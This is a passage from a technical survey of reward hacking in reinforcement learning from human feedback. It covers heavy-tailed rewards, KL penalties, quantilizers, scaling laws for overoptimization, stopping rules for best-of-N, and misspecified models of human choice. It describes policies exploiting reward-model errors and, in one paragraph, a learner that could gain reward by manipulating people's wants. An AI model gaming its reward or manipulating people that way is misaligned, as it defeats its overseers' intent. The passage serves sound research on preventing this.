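For rewards with no upper limit, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish specified rewards by their tails, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the probability of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that when the specified reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average specified reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

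The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the increase in probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as the threshold rises. Here are the costs of adding at least about 10 to the average reward, for a heavy tail and a light one:

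| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, tail 1/t³ | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the intended reward has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's as KL goes to zero, so in the limit all of the extra specified reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy in this limit does as well as the reference on the intended reward. They also note that these policies are one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them.

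Chi-squared divergence solves this problem if the reward has finite variance, but KL divergence between occupancy measures doesn't. For the 1/t³ tail, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 at the first threshold and 100 million at the second. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the correlation is undefined and the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't apply either.

Kwa and colleagues have a more encouraging theorem for light tails. Suppose the specified reward is the sum of the intended reward and an independent error, both light-tailed, and the intended reward has no upper limit. Then the average intended reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The factor e^(R̂/β) splits into one factor for the intended reward and another for the error, and because the two are independent, training improves the intended reward as if the error weren't there.

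Independence is also the assumption most likely to fail. Rewards in the running example lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails, but a low KL coefficient still leads to D because the only error is on the worst response. It also isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only responses of middling quality have errors. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, so selecting for high scores can't raise quality beyond that level.

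They examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was very unlikely to write it. Making the model produce it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

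This is decent evidence that those two models had no enormous errors that a policy could reach with little KL divergence. It is weaker evidence about rare errors in general, since a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a response that occurs once in 100,000 tries. It also doesn't explain why earlier experiments found that training on reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality aren't independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training on human feedback.

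*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites recent papers that drop the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. The paper instead penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the specified reward. If the intended reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak must be an error. In the paper's experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges, this method worked better than a KL penalty.

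It offers a different kind of protection, though, with no bound on losses relative to the reference policy. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and Ackermann and colleagues say that it doesn't cover regions where the specified reward is flat but wrong. In the running example, if the policy's parameters set the response probabilities directly, both the gradient and the penalty vanish as the policy approaches always answering D, so D remains the best answer under the new objective. At most, the penalty could change whether training reaches that policy.

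### Quantilizers

A more direct way to limit rare behaviour is to cap how much more common any response can become. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as one alternative. It ranks the reference policy's responses by specified reward, keeps the top-ranked responses that make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

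No response can then be more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm from response a, and is never negative, it follows that

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the reference policy.

This inequality holds for every possible measure of harm h, including ones nobody has thought of, and requires no estimate of the correlation or the reward error. The quantilizer also earns the highest specified reward of any policy that satisfies the inequality for every h. Satisfying it for every h is the same as giving each response at most 1/q times its reference probability. A policy maximizes specified reward under that cap by giving the top-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest, as the quantilizer does.

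In the example, C and D together make up exactly the top 10 per cent.

| q | Probability of D | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer earns slightly more than the policy that maximises the correlation bound. The designer must still choose how hard to optimise, since q = 0.001 again leads to always answering D. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about keeping only responses whose specified reward exceeds a threshold, where raising the threshold amounts to lowering q. If the error is independent of the intended reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in intended reward disappears as the threshold rises.

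Whether the multiplier is acceptable also depends on the harm. With q = 0.1, a mistake the reference policy makes once in a million tries could happen once in 100,000, which may be acceptable for a bad answer but perhaps not for a disaster. In tasks with many steps, the cap has to apply to whole sequences of actions. If the agent quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely, for much the same reason that penalties on action probabilities fail.

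### When the reference policy is the problem

All these guarantees are relative to the reference policy, so their value depends on how good that policy is. If the reference policy gave D half the time, a guarantee of doing no worse would be worth little, and the quantilizer's limit on harm would be useless.

The penalties also don't distinguish harmful unusual behaviour from excellent unusual behaviour. Suppose the reference policy gave C as rarely as it gives D, once in a thousand tries. Always answering C and always answering D would then have the same KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and quantilizer cap. They would differ only in the specified reward, which is higher for D. Loosening the penalty enough to allow C would therefore allow D as well.

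The pandemic results may show this drawback. Laidlaw and colleagues trained that reference policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. Training on the intended reward raised that reward from −12.26 to −2.65, while the best penalised policy reached −10.24, about a fifth of that improvement. If the best lockdown policies are very different from those in the mixture, a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking would also keep training from reaching them.

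## How far to optimise: early stopping and the limits set by data

With penalties, quantilizers and best-of-N sampling, the designer must still choose how hard to optimise, and the best choice depends on the intended reward. Researchers have therefore measured where the intended reward peaks and tried to prove when training can safely stop.

### A measured peak

Later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against each small model and tracked its score from the large model, which represented the intended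 reward.

That score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in score:

- best-of-N sampling: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted scores well up to N = 60,000.

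Larger reward models had a lower β, so their curves bent down later. More training data also helped, but α and β did not follow a clean formula as the data grew. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so a KL limit tuned for one method doesn't apply to the other. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the score depended only on the divergence reached in training, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

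The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Single prompts can behave quite differently, so a stopping point that is right on average can be wrong for one of them, as it would be for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by specified reward was a sponge, which the large model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55.

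The same pattern appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, though a parabola in d fits about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards based on written grading criteria. The model's independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the specified reward kept rising to 72 per cent.

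All these curves compare one automatic score with another. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

### Why the score falls

As the theorem on light-tailed errors suggests, independent noise in the reward needn't make intended reward peak and then fall. If the noise and the intended reward are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in specified reward is a gain in intended reward, however far selection goes. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

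For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a more exact explanation. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With small N, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With large N, the group with the wider spread wins, because its extremes reach further. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

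N = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. The formula is very sensitive. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when σ_w is 1.5, 260 when it is 1.3 and 270,000 when it is 1.2.

Yano and colleagues examined several leading reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread. They propose a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops when the sample size passes the estimated crossover. With a reward model especially prone to hacking, the rule improved accuracy on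 the problems where best-of-N accuracy declined, and used fewer samples. It gave no improvement where accuracy kept rising. The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which is one of the things a designer would want to check.

### When there is only one peak

Finding the best stopping point is much easier if the curve has a single peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that it does, and call the peak the hacking threshold. They rank the reference policy's responses by specified reward, so that the rank u runs evenly from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the intended reward at rank u, best-of-N earns on average

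f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

Their theorem covers any family of policies, indexed by a strength θ, that meets two conditions. Raising θ must always shift relative probability towards higher ranks (strict total positivity of order two), and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ must increase with rank. Best-of-N meets both. For any such family and any bounded intended reward, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

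In the proof, the slope of f equals an average of r(u) times that derivative. The derivative is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, so the product changes sign once. A classical theorem by Samuel Karlin implies that averaging a fixed function over such a family can't add sign changes as θ varies, but the product here itself changes with θ.

This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.6 and above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. The average reward from best-of-N then rises from 0.110 with one sample to 0.130 with two, falls to 0.088 with seven, and climbs towards 1 as N increases further. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the available reward.

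A weaker version holds for best-of-N. Integrating by parts gives the slope as

f′(N) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · (−ln u) · u^N du.

The function r′(u) · (−ln u) doesn't depend on N, so Karlin's theorem applies, and f changes direction no more often than the intended reward does along the ranking. So f has at most one peak if the intended reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls. The four responses meet this condition, because intended reward rises from A to C and drops at D, and f peaks at N = 31.

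Reward hacking can occur even when the curve has no peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the specified reward without changing quality.

Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold with a method called HedgeTune, which uses responses with both specified and intended rewards to solve f′(N) = 0 numerically. HedgeTune also tunes soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. In one test, they made the specified reward wrong for only the top 5 per cent of responses. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-N produced about 10 per cent more intended reward than ordinary best-of-N.

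The method works only if the calibration sample contains the errors that matter. In the running example, a sample of 100 hand-scored responses will probably miss D. Intended reward then seems to rise with rank throughout, so HedgeTune gives no stopping point. If D appears once and the other shares are about right, D's estimated frequency is 1 per cent and the method stops at N = 11, which is too early but loses only 0.04 in intended reward.

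Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the approach to combinations of several models and use a small calibration sample to set the models' weights. They analyse questions with two possible answers. If each model is right 69 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, ten models together reach about 94 per cent accuracy. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reach only 75 per cent, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 76 per cent.

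### A stopping rule from geometry

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that requires a limit on how much the training reward can differ from the intended reward, but no samples of the intended reward during training.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. As in the proof about unhackable rewards, each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. Training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent in specified reward. Inside the polytope, this path runs straight in the direction of the specified reward, and the intended reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns to run along it. The new direction may lower the intended reward,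 and the same can happen at each face the path hits later.

Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, where θ is no more than 90 degrees. The rule stops before the first step for which

(gain in specified reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖.

Here ‖R̂‖ is the length of the specified reward vector, after removing any part that no policy can affect. The left side is ‖R̂‖ times the cosine of the angle φ between the step and the specified reward. Any intended reward within θ of the specified one is at an angle of at most φ + θ to the step, so it cannot fall until φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently until cos φ < sin θ. On a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so stopping at that point also gives the best worst case of any point on the path.

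To see the rule at work, suppose that response D has an intended reward of 0.7 instead of 0. The angle between the rewards is then about 34 degrees, and the rule stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 0.25. Steepest ascent from an even mixture goes through these points:

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Gain per unit of distance on the way there | Specified reward | Intended reward |
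|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | – | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 0, 17%, 33%, 50% | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.717 |
| 0, 0, 33%, 67% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.733 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.700 |

The rule stops at the third point, where intended reward is highest. Any limit between about 19 and 39 degrees would give the same result. A larger limit would stop training earlier. A limit of 18 degrees, which is too small to be correct, would let training continue to D.

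With D's original intended reward of 0, the angle is about 112 degrees, so the rule allows no optimisation. The angle gives every response equal weight, however rarely the reference policy produces it, so the error on D dominates. Steepest ascent would lower the intended reward from the first step, whereas a KL penalty allowed a gain of 0.19 in the same example. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as how far it goes.

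Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grid worlds, trees and environments with random transitions. They drew pairs of random rewards and mixed them to get specified rewards at various angles from the intended one. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results, the intended reward rose and then fell. The rule eliminated all of these drops.

But the stopping rule also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the intended reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest with random transitions, where the median was about 0.1 per cent, and largest in a grid world where the agent could fall off a cliff. Four fifths of the runs had no drop in intended reward to prevent, so the rule mostly lost reward unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it when avoiding such a drop is essential.

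Like the occupancy penalty, their rule requires estimates of occupancy measures. It also requires a valid limit on the angle. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as optimising without any rule.

### How much gain a given amount of data allows

None of these methods shows how the best stopping point depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that combines the two. In their model, there is a large collection of possible responses, whose intended rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The designer chooses M pairs of responses to compare without knowing their rewards, and the base policy also ignores rewards. If the trained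 policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, its average gain in intended reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives a separate limit for divergence and for data. Let Δ be the gain and t any positive number. A standard inequality for KL divergence gives

t · Δ ≤ K + ln E₀[e^(t · (R − μ))],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy and μ is the mean reward. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so R − μ is normally distributed and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

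For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, the amount by which the best suitable response among those 2M exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding averages for the suitable responses, which gives

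E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t · E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the right side, which is ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. Minimising over t as before gives the limit σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both arguments allow for noisy comparisons and hold for any training method and any size of reward model.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit only from about 5.16σ to 5.29σ. The divergence at which the two limits meet rises from 13.3 to 14.0, so twice as much feedback justifies only a little more optimisation.

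The limit is reasonably tight. With 300,000 comparisons, a designer could compare every pair among 774 responses. If the comparisons are noise-free, they identify the best response, which is on average about 3.2σ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues use this construction to show that the achievable gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit as K and the data grow.

Beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM), however, the limit is flat, so the formula doesn't predict a peak. Whether the intended reward falls depends on the reward model. In the construction, the specified reward of each response is its expected intended reward given the comparisons. This makes a policy's average specified and intended rewards equal, so further optimisation can't do harm on average. Real reward models lack this property, which is why Aouad and colleagues advise keeping K near ln(pM).

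### Testing the law

In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the judgements and a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each one, they found the value of N at which best-of-N sampling scored highest according to the 70-billion-parameter model, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

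The peak gain closely followed a + b · √(ln M), where a and b are fitted constants. This curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, it explained 99.2 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M.

That is strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent in the same case and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Including the square root improved the fit significantly only for the two larger reward models. Finding each peak also required the large model's scores, and a designer would have no equivalent.

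The experiment doesn't test the numerical limit either. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8, so the divergence limit is 4σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit could be lower than this only if p were below about 0.5 per cent. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. But all the test prompts were new, so the gains came entirely from the reward models' ability to generalise. In the theory, by contrast, the rewards are independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about a response outside the data.

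The limit also depends on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. The large model's scores were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. In the running example, always answering C has a divergence of 2.31, which gives a limit of 0.290. The actual gain of 0.301 exceeds this limit because the four rewards aren't normally distributed.

More seriously, the model excludes by assumption the rare disasters that would make a stopping rule most valuable. Under a normal distribution, a response 10σ below the mean would occur less than once in 10²² draws. Because the distribution is symmetric, the same proof also limits average losses. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, no policy can average more than 5.16σ below the base policy. But if one response in a thousand caused a loss of 5,000σ, these losses would cancel an average gain of 5σ, and 300,000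 comparisons of ordinary responses might never include such a response.

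## When the model of the human is wrong

Learning a reward from people requires a model of how their behaviour or choices depend on what they want. If that model is wrong, more feedback reduces the random error in the learned reward but not the systematic error.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what this method can infer when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is consistent with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

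Every reward can then explain any policy π, because some planner maps every reward to π. Suppose a person always answers C. The intended rewards explain this if the person always picks the best response, but so do the mirror-image rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 1 for A, B, C and D if the person always picks the worst. A system trained on the mirror-image rewards would always answer D.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that the "no free lunch" theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies here too, with the same lower bound on worst-case regret.

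The usual response to such theorems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as possible. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that follows π regardless of the reward. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Given a program that produces any pair explaining π, a few more lines are enough to compute π and build one of these absurd pairs from it.

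A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. But reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

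The paper illustrates the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and believe, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and calling is rational under both.

We could settle the question by learning how Alice reached her decision, or by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's hand. But the second test works only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observation alone can't supply them. Any guarantee for a reward inferred from behaviour needs at least one normative assumption.

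The ambiguity also matters when a system influences the person it is learning from. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may have wanted it, or the advert may have overridden their judgement. If the system assigns even a small probability to the first explanation, manipulating people into wanting things that are easy to supply may increase its expected reward.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

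Most algorithms assume that the person is roughly rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far real behaviour can depart from this assumption before the inferred reward goes wrong. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, which predicts a policy from a reward, and let g map a reward to the policy the person actually follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the person's true reward.

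The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to the intended reward R. The definition also requires that f give the right answer when f is correct, that f can account for every policy g produces, and that f and g differ. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies identically.

| Model of the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
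|---|---|---|
| Optimal: takes only the best actions | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational: takes an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its long-run value | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy: maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

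The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust. If a person answers C 40 per cent of the time, A 30 per cent, B 20 per cent and D 10 per cent, the learner correctly infers that C is best but wrongly ranks A above B. This error does no harm if training continues until the policy always gives the best response. With a penalty or early stopping, the policy still mixes responses, so the ranking of the other responses matters too.

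Even a wrong β can do harm in practice. If people are half as noisy as the learner assumes, the learner infers reward differences twice as large as the true ones. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. In the running example, this would be like raising the optimisation pressure from 11 to 22, which reduces intended reward from 0.69 to 0.44.

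### A small error in the discount rate

Behavioural models also include the rate at which the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a learner with the wrong discount rate isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policies, but they presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, shows that this isn't guaranteed.

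Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or detour through a middle state. The person discounts by 0.98 per step, but the learner assumes 0.99.

| | Direct route | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Value of detour at 0.99 | Value of detour at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible learned reward | 1 | 198 | −200 | 0 | 2 |

The person values the direct route at 1 and the detour at 0. The learned reward gives the same values at the learner's assumed rate, so it fits the person's behaviour perfectly. But at the person's real rate it makes the detour worth 2, and a system that optimised it at that rate would take the detour. Using 0.99 throughout is no safer. If the intended rewards for the detour were −196 and 200, the person would still value it at 0, although it would be worth 2 at 0.99.

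The learned reward in the table comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ. Shaping never changes the ranking of policies at discount rate γ, but it can change the ranking at any other rate.

The general theorem uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed and actual discount rates differ at all, and actions affect what happens next, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, which is about the typical distance between unrelated rewards. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which potential shaping doesn't change the predicted behaviour, including all three in the earlier table. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)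 concludes that this kind of result should apply to most behavioural models.

The same happens if the learner is wrong about how actions change the state. Suppose an agent in a grid world with slippery floors tries to move right, and ends up to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

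These are worst cases, and the detour example needs rewards 200 times as large as the one that matters. If no learned reward could exceed 10 in size, the error in the discount rate could change the detour's value by at most 0.1, too little to affect the decision. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest restricting the class of rewards to exclude the pairs that cause the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. But this restores the guarantee only if the intended reward belongs to the restricted class. They also suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data.

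Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that, for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Some error is inevitable because a learner always estimates the policy from a finite sample. However, the proof uses pairs of rewards that are numerically almost equal, such as a tiny reward and its negative. By the 2ε bound, confusing two such rewards does very little harm in absolute terms, because the person is nearly indifferent.

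### Choices that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons of responses avoid some of these difficulties, though they also need a behavioural model. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, but real choices also depend on how easy the responses are to compare.

In this example, which leaves out D, B is a visibly improved version of A, so nearly everyone sees that it is better. C is better still, but it takes a different approach and is harder to judge. Designers collect the same very large number of choices for each pair.

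| Pair | Actual choices | Predictions of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 90% | 78% |
| C over A | 60% | 72% |
| C over B | 55% | 43% |

Most people prefer the better response in every pair. Yet the fitted scores are 0 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.96 for C, so training favours B and loses 0.2 in intended reward. When each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In every 300 choices, B wins 135 times and C 115 times, because B's large margin over A outweighs its narrow loss to C. Collecting more choices in the same proportions does not change the scores.

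The result also depends on which pairs of responses the designers compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits the data perfectly and ranks C first. If they draw both responses from the reference policy, as the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimisation requires, most comparisons are between A and B, and B's lead over C grows.

Designers can detect this error by asking many people about the same pair and comparing their choices with the model's predictions. A weaker assumption, that most people prefer the best response to each alternative, would also be enough here. With enough choices for every pair, a learner can then pick the response that wins all its comparisons, without fitting scores. That is feasible for three responses, but a language model can write far too many to compare every pair.

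### Several imperfect judges

Developers often combine choices from several people, reward models and automatic tools. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what this can achieve when every source is somewhat wrong. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's with probability p*ₖ, but source m does so with probability pₖᵐ. The theory limits the total error of each source:

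Σₖ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω.

Regret is the learner's shortfall, summed over episodes, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers its behaviour to the reference policy's. If the learner knows how the environment works and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, Shi and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to at most order

d · √(K/M) + d · ω.

More sources shrink the first term by averaging out random noise, but they do not reduce the second. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than max{√(K/M), ω}.

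A simple case shows why the ω can't disappear. Suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge prefers the better one to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the worse one with probability ½. Suppose also that every source chooses by tossing a fair coin. This stays within the limit on total error, because each choice is off by at most ω/K. But the choices give no information about which action is better, so if each action is equally likely to be the better one, the learner picks the worse one half the time. Its expected regret is therefore ω/2, however many sources there are.

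A learner that treats every source as ideal can do much worse. Shi and colleagues consider one that pools all the choices, fits them by ordinary least squares and allows only for random noise. On some problems its regret is at least of order ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With K = 10,000 episodes, 4 sources and ω = 50, and ignoring constants, the achievable regret is about 100, whereas this learner's is at least 5,000 on those problems.

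The naive learner fails because the systematic error enters its estimates and its margin of uncertainty is too narrow to include the truth. Since it favours actions that might be good, it can keep returning to one that the sources overrate. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to episodes where its estimate is uncertain, which stops the errors from compounding. If the algorithm also has to learn how the environment works, its regret bound gains a term that grows as √K. Adding sources doesn't shrink this term, because they all judge the same behaviour.

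The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too low. Checking the limit would require choices from an ideal judge. The limit also has to grow with K if the sources make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the reference policy always answers A, and every source scores D at 1. The ideal judge would prefer D to A 40 per cent of the time, but the sources do so 65 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, these errors add up to about 2,440, so ω must be at least that large. Always answering D instead of C has a regret of about 1,970, so the bound does not rule this out.

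### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to, and a learner can mistake this step towards a goal for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how the standard way of learning from choices produces the error described earlier, in which an agent never moves past an instrumental goal.

The agent receives a reward of −1 at the instrumental goal, M at the terminal goal, and 0 at the common state, where it waits between journeys. An agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always keeps moving averages a reward of 1.12 per step.

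The relative value of a state is the total reward above this average that such an agent can expect when it starts there. Suppose people compare two moves from the same state and choose according to the relative value of the state each move leads to, but the learner's Bradley–Terry model assumes they choose according to immediate reward. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the relative value, up to a constant.

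| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

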